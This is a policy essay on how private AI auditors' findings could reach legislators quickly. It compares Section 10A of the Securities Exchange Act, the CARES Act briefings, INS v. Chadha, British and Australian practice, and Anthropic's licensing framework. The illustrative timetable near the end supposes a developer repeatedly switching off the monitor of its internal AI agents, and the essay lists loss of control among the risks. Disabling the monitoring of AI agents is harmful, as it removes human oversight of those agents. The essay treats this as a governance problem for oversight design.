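Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies to accountants who audit listed companies. An accountant who finds signs of an illegal act must work out whether it probably happened. Unless the act is clearly trivial, the accountant must make sure management and the board's audit committee know about it.

The accountant must then report to the full board, but only if the act materially affects the accounts, the company has failed to put it right, and that failure would probably lead the accountant to resign or depart from a standard audit report. After receiving the report, the company has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and to give the accountant a copy of its notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the accountant has one more business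 day to send the report to the SEC. The accountant may also resign, but must still send the report. The law protects accountants from private lawsuits over the contents of these reports.

Accountants rarely reach that step. GAO counted only about 30 such reports between 1996 and 2003, a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. This may be because companies usually correct the problem once the board knows, or because accountants avoid conclusions that would lose them a client, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

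An AI version of Section 10A would need a different trigger. An effect on the accounts is a poor measure of danger, and a developer that breaks a voluntary safety policy may not have broken any law. Section 10A reports also go only to the SEC, so an AI version would have to add a legislative committee as a recipient. It would also have to protect auditors from claims for breach of contract, because many of them have signed confidentiality terms.

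### Monthly briefings during the pandemic

The CARES Act, the main US pandemic relief law of March 2020, ordered GAO to monitor the federal response. GAO had to offer the relevant committees a briefing at least once a month during the national emergency, and publish a report within 90 days and then every other month for a year. These deadlines applied whether or not anyone had found a problem. Agencies still had to answer GAO's recommendations within 180 days, though the Act created no special duty to respond.

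Congress gave GAO $20 million to oversee the pandemic response, along with the right to see the records of private companies that received aid. To give useful briefings on AI, GAO would need a similar right to see the records of developers and their auditors.

With monthly briefings, a finding would wait about two weeks on average before reaching legislators. That is too slow for an emergency but much faster than a yearly report. The briefings would also let members and their staff learn the subject before they had to judge an urgent finding. The main risk is that members would stop attending after several briefings in a row with nothing new.

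### The case for telling a committee directly

None of these procedures lets a private auditor take a finding straight to a committee. The argument for allowing this is that some findings lose much of their value if legislators wait for the public version. That is true of a danger in a model that is about to be released or that staff already use, but less true of a finding about how a company makes decisions, so the argument applies to only a minority of findings.

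It also assumes that whoever receives a finding first may have reasons to withhold it. A developer wants to protect its launch, and a minister who has approved a model doesn't want to learn that the approval was a mistake. Most officials probably pass on what the law requires, but the complaints of 2019 and 2025 show that a deadline doesn't guarantee it. A committee can't subpoena a withheld report unless it knows the report exists.

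The auditor then has to be right often enough for the committee to take notices seriously. As an invented example, suppose auditors look into 100 possible problems a year, five of them serious. If they recognise four of the five but wrongly report one in ten of the others, the committee will get 13 or 14 notices, most of them false alarms. If a second reviewer has to agree, and makes independent mistakes at the same rates, the committee will get about four notices, three of them real. But the two reviewers together will miss about two of the five serious problems instead of one. Any rule that uses a second check to reduce false alarms will also miss some serious problems that a single reviewer would have reported.

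Qualified reviewers can also disagree about what is urgent. According to Newsday, Christopher Fox, the inspector general who finally sent Congress the complaint about Gabbard, said he would have called it non-urgent, in which case lawmakers would never have received it. He sent it because his predecessor had called it urgent. An AI auditor could notify legislators at once if the notice stated how sure the auditor was and whether anyone had checked the finding.

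A committee could still receive more notices than its staff can read. The best protection is a high threshold like the one in Section 10A, which requires the problem to be both serious and uncorrected. Section 10A produced about 30 reports in seven years from thousands of listed companies. That volume would not overload a committee, but the threshold may be too high for AI.

Another premise is that committees can handle a notice without doing more harm than good. The obvious worry is leaks, which Congress has ways to limit. Newsday reports that the 2025 complaint was delivered by hand to only eight congressional leaders, and that the whistleblower's lawyer had heard officials redacted it heavily first. According to KRDO, Fox wrote that officials would ordinarily brief those leaders only verbally on such sensitive material.

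Even so, a legislature can't guarantee secrecy. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on this when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A notice about an AI model should therefore leave out anything that would be dangerous to publish. It only needs to identify the company and the rule or danger involved, and state how confident the auditor is and what the company has done about it. Members can hear the technical details later in a closed briefing.

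Partisan use is harder to prevent. A chair could exploit a notice about a company that supports the other party, or ignore one about an ally. Sending each notice to the chair and the ranking member at the same time, and the company's reply when it arrives, would at least stop one side from controlling the notice.

Faster reporting would not stop people from attacking the source of a finding. In 2026 ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* claimed that the inspector general had relied on second-hand information and biased witnesses in 2019. ODNI answers to the president accused in the whistleblower complaint, and the White House's own record of his call with Ukraine's president confirms that he raised an investigation of Biden. An auditor who reports on a politically connected developer should expect similar accusations and will need good records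 to answer them.

Committees also lack technical staff. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection to an earlier version of SB 813, arguing that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to set audit standards for every industry that uses AI (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). A committee that receives a notice has an easier job, since it mainly has to decide whether to ask questions. GAO has a science and technology team that could help the committee understand the answers.

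The strongest objection is that a developer's employees may tell an auditor less if they think their words will reach Congress. While audits are voluntary, the company can also stop inviting auditors. Aviation offers some support for this objection. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them. Pilots would probably report less without that protection.

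An AI rule could protect candour by exempting mistakes that the company has already corrected, though legislators would then not learn of some near misses. The rule could also make notification mandatory. According to the same California analysis, trade associations have argued that auditors should keep business information confidential "unless legally compelled to disclose". Mandatory notification would fit that exception and prevent auditors from competing for clients by promising to stay quiet.

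The argument therefore supports only a narrow duty. Auditors would report serious, uncorrected problems to the regulator, and to the committee if the regulator had not passed them on within a week. Until the law requires audits, auditors could lose some of their access even under this narrow duty.

### Why Congress may be unable to act in time

A committee may hear of a danger before a release and still have no power to stop the release. The main reason is *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. In 1974, an immigration judge let Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the United States. The law then allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and the House overruled this one in December 1975.

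The Court struck down that power by seven votes to two. It held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only if both chambers pass the measure and present it to the president, who can veto it. The same reasoning rules out a veto by a single committee. Congress therefore could not pass a law giving a Senate committee two weeks to block a regulator's approval of an AI model.

Congress could pass a bill to block the model, but the president would probably veto it if his own officials had approved the model. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even without a veto, legislation is usually slow. Amodei observed in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI develops enormously.

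Congress can move faster in a crisis. President Trump signed the CARES Act two weeks after declaring a national emergency. But the harm was already visible by then, whereas an audit finding usually describes something that hasn't happened yet and that the company disputes.

A committee can still use informal pressure. After 1983, federal agencies often continued to ask committees' permission before moving money between programmes, because the same committees controlled their budgets. An AI regulator might delay an approval for the same reason. This would work less well if the White House made the real decision.

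### What parliaments can do

British ministers sit in Parliament, and if the Speaker of the House of Commons grants an urgent question, a minister has to come and answer it that day. A government with a majority can also legislate quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers take control of steelmaking sites, to keep British Steel's blast furnaces running.

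A minister who shares a committee's alarm about an AI model could use the government's majority to get the power to block it within days, but one who disagrees can usually rely on that majority to defeat the committee. Fast notice therefore helps MPs most when the government has not yet made up its mind.

Either chamber of Australia's parliament can also cancel many kinds of regulation, a power that *Chadha* denies to Congress, and the government often lacks a majority in the Senate. Britain's House of Commons can reject many regulations too, although it last annulled one in 1979. A parliament could extend these powers from regulations to approvals of AI models, but its members would then be voting on individual companies' products under heavy lobbying and with little expertise.

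### Deciding the consequences in advance

Congress can avoid the need for a fast vote by deciding in advance what happens after an audit. A law could prohibit releasing a sufficiently powerful model without a report from a qualified auditor, or while a serious finding remains uncorrected. A regulator or court would then only have to apply the rule. *Chadha* would not prevent this, because both chambers and the president would have agreed to the rule beforehand.

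Amodei's essay proposes a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the assessment showed unacceptable risk.

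The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay gives more detail. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published a required safety report or independent evaluation.
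- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options for lawmakers to combine. The rules would cover Anthropic, so it has an interest in how strict they are.

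The framework is weaker than the essay's comparison with aircraft suggests. It requires evaluators to review a developer's latest risk report, which may appear only every six months. It does not clearly require a new outside review before each release, so a developer could launch a model between reviews, and the ban would then apply to its next model. A stricter law would require a new review for each major release, and another before staff begin using a dangerous model internally.

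A rule about a missing audit is much easier to enforce than one about a failed audit, because anyone can check whether a report exists, but a company will dispute a judgement that its model is too dangerous. An automatic rule also works only as well as the measurement that triggers it. Since 1991, American banking law has generally required regulators to take over a bank within 90 days if its capital falls to a critical level. GAO concluded in 2011 that this rule had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because capital tends to fall only after a bank is already in trouble. AI auditors have nothing as precise as a capital ratio to trigger such a rule.

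Industry critics mainly fear delay. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He warned of long queues for approval and a disadvantage in competing with China (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*).

The length of the queues would depend mostly on the number of auditors. Suppose six developers each release four covered models a year, and each audit takes one team four weeks. That is 96 weeks of work, almost the full capacity of two teams, so models would wait whenever several arrived together. Four teams would remove most of the delay. But trade associations told California legislators in 2025 that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", and Anthropic accepts that a mature system doesn't yet exist. Its framework would still require developers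 to engage an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, which seems optimistic.

Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and AI-generated content. This only partly answers Sacks, because labelling rules don't delay a release. A short delay may be justified for a model that could help with a large cyberattack, but it would still put American developers at a disadvantage if Chinese developers faced nothing similar.

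Sacks also accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Fortune (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in November 2025, saying that warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks were a way to get open-source models restricted. Amodei responds that Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies, and the framework's thresholds would do so. They would not exempt a large company that publishes its models' weights. Such a company would have more to lose from a strict rule because it can't reverse a release.

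People who distrust licensing object instead that a government able to block a dangerous model can also block a company it dislikes. The Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic's models support this worry, even though, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the administration's June executive order states that it does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Anthropic's framework includes several protections against abuse. The agency could act only on the four listed grounds, would have to treat similar models alike, and might have to ask a court to impose any penalty. But a court case may take months, which would bring back the delay that the advance rule was meant to remove. For imminent dangers, the framework suggests temporary restrictions that would lapse unless a court upheld them within a set time. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it would still need judges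 who can assess technical evidence quickly.

Aviation also has weaknesses as a model, because a legal power to block a product does little good if the regulator relies too heavily on the company for information. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second, later than many other countries did.

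Blocking releases would also raise the pressure on auditors, because one unfavourable conclusion could cost a developer billions of dollars. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially in high-stakes cases. The Gujarat experiment suggests that random assignment can help if someone also rechecks the auditors' work.

Congress could reasonably start by banning the release of major models without an adequate audit. If a model fails its audit, a short provisional ban followed by quick court review would be safer than a permanent automatic ban or no ban.

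### An illustrative timetable

The illustrative timetable below is not before any legislature. It combines deadlines from existing rules, none of which currently applies to private AI auditors. Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027 an auditor concludes that a developer keeps switching off the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and that its executives have refused to stop.

| Latest date | Step | Where the deadline comes from |
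|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 1 February | The auditor reports to the developer's board | Section 10A, which requires a report as soon as practicable |
| Day 1, 2 February | The developer tells the regulator and copies in the auditor | Section 10A: one business day |
| Day 2, 3 February | If no copy has arrived, the auditor sends the regulator its own report | Section 10A: one more business day |
| Day 9, 10 February | The regulator sends the report to the committee's chair and ranking member, with any comments | Seven-day letter: seven calendar days |
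| Day 16, 17 February | A second reviewer says whether the finding is credible | Urgent-concern procedure: 14 calendar days |
| Day 30, 3 March | The developer replies to the committee in writing | GAO's usual limit for comments on a draft: 30 days |
| Day 39, 12 March | The committee holds a closed briefing with the auditor | CARES Act: at least one briefing a month |

The second reviewer checks the report after the committee has received it. If the committee had to wait for that check, it would get the report on day 23 and might not hold its briefing until day 53. That is slightly longer than the seven weeks that the median leading AI model stays in first place.

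A worried chair need not wait for the monthly briefing and could arrange one on day 10. Members would then hear from the auditor before they had the developer's reply, so they might need a second meeting. If the developer instead had the 180 days that federal agencies get to answer GAO's recommendations, its reply would not be due until the end of July.

If the regulator had sent nothing by day 9, the auditor would contact the committee on day 10, a step that today could breach the auditor's contract.

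The developer might also ignore the deadline for its reply. The committee could issue a subpoena, but under *Chadha* it could not block the company's next release as a penalty. The law that set the timetable would have to include that penalty, for example by barring new releases until the developer had replied.
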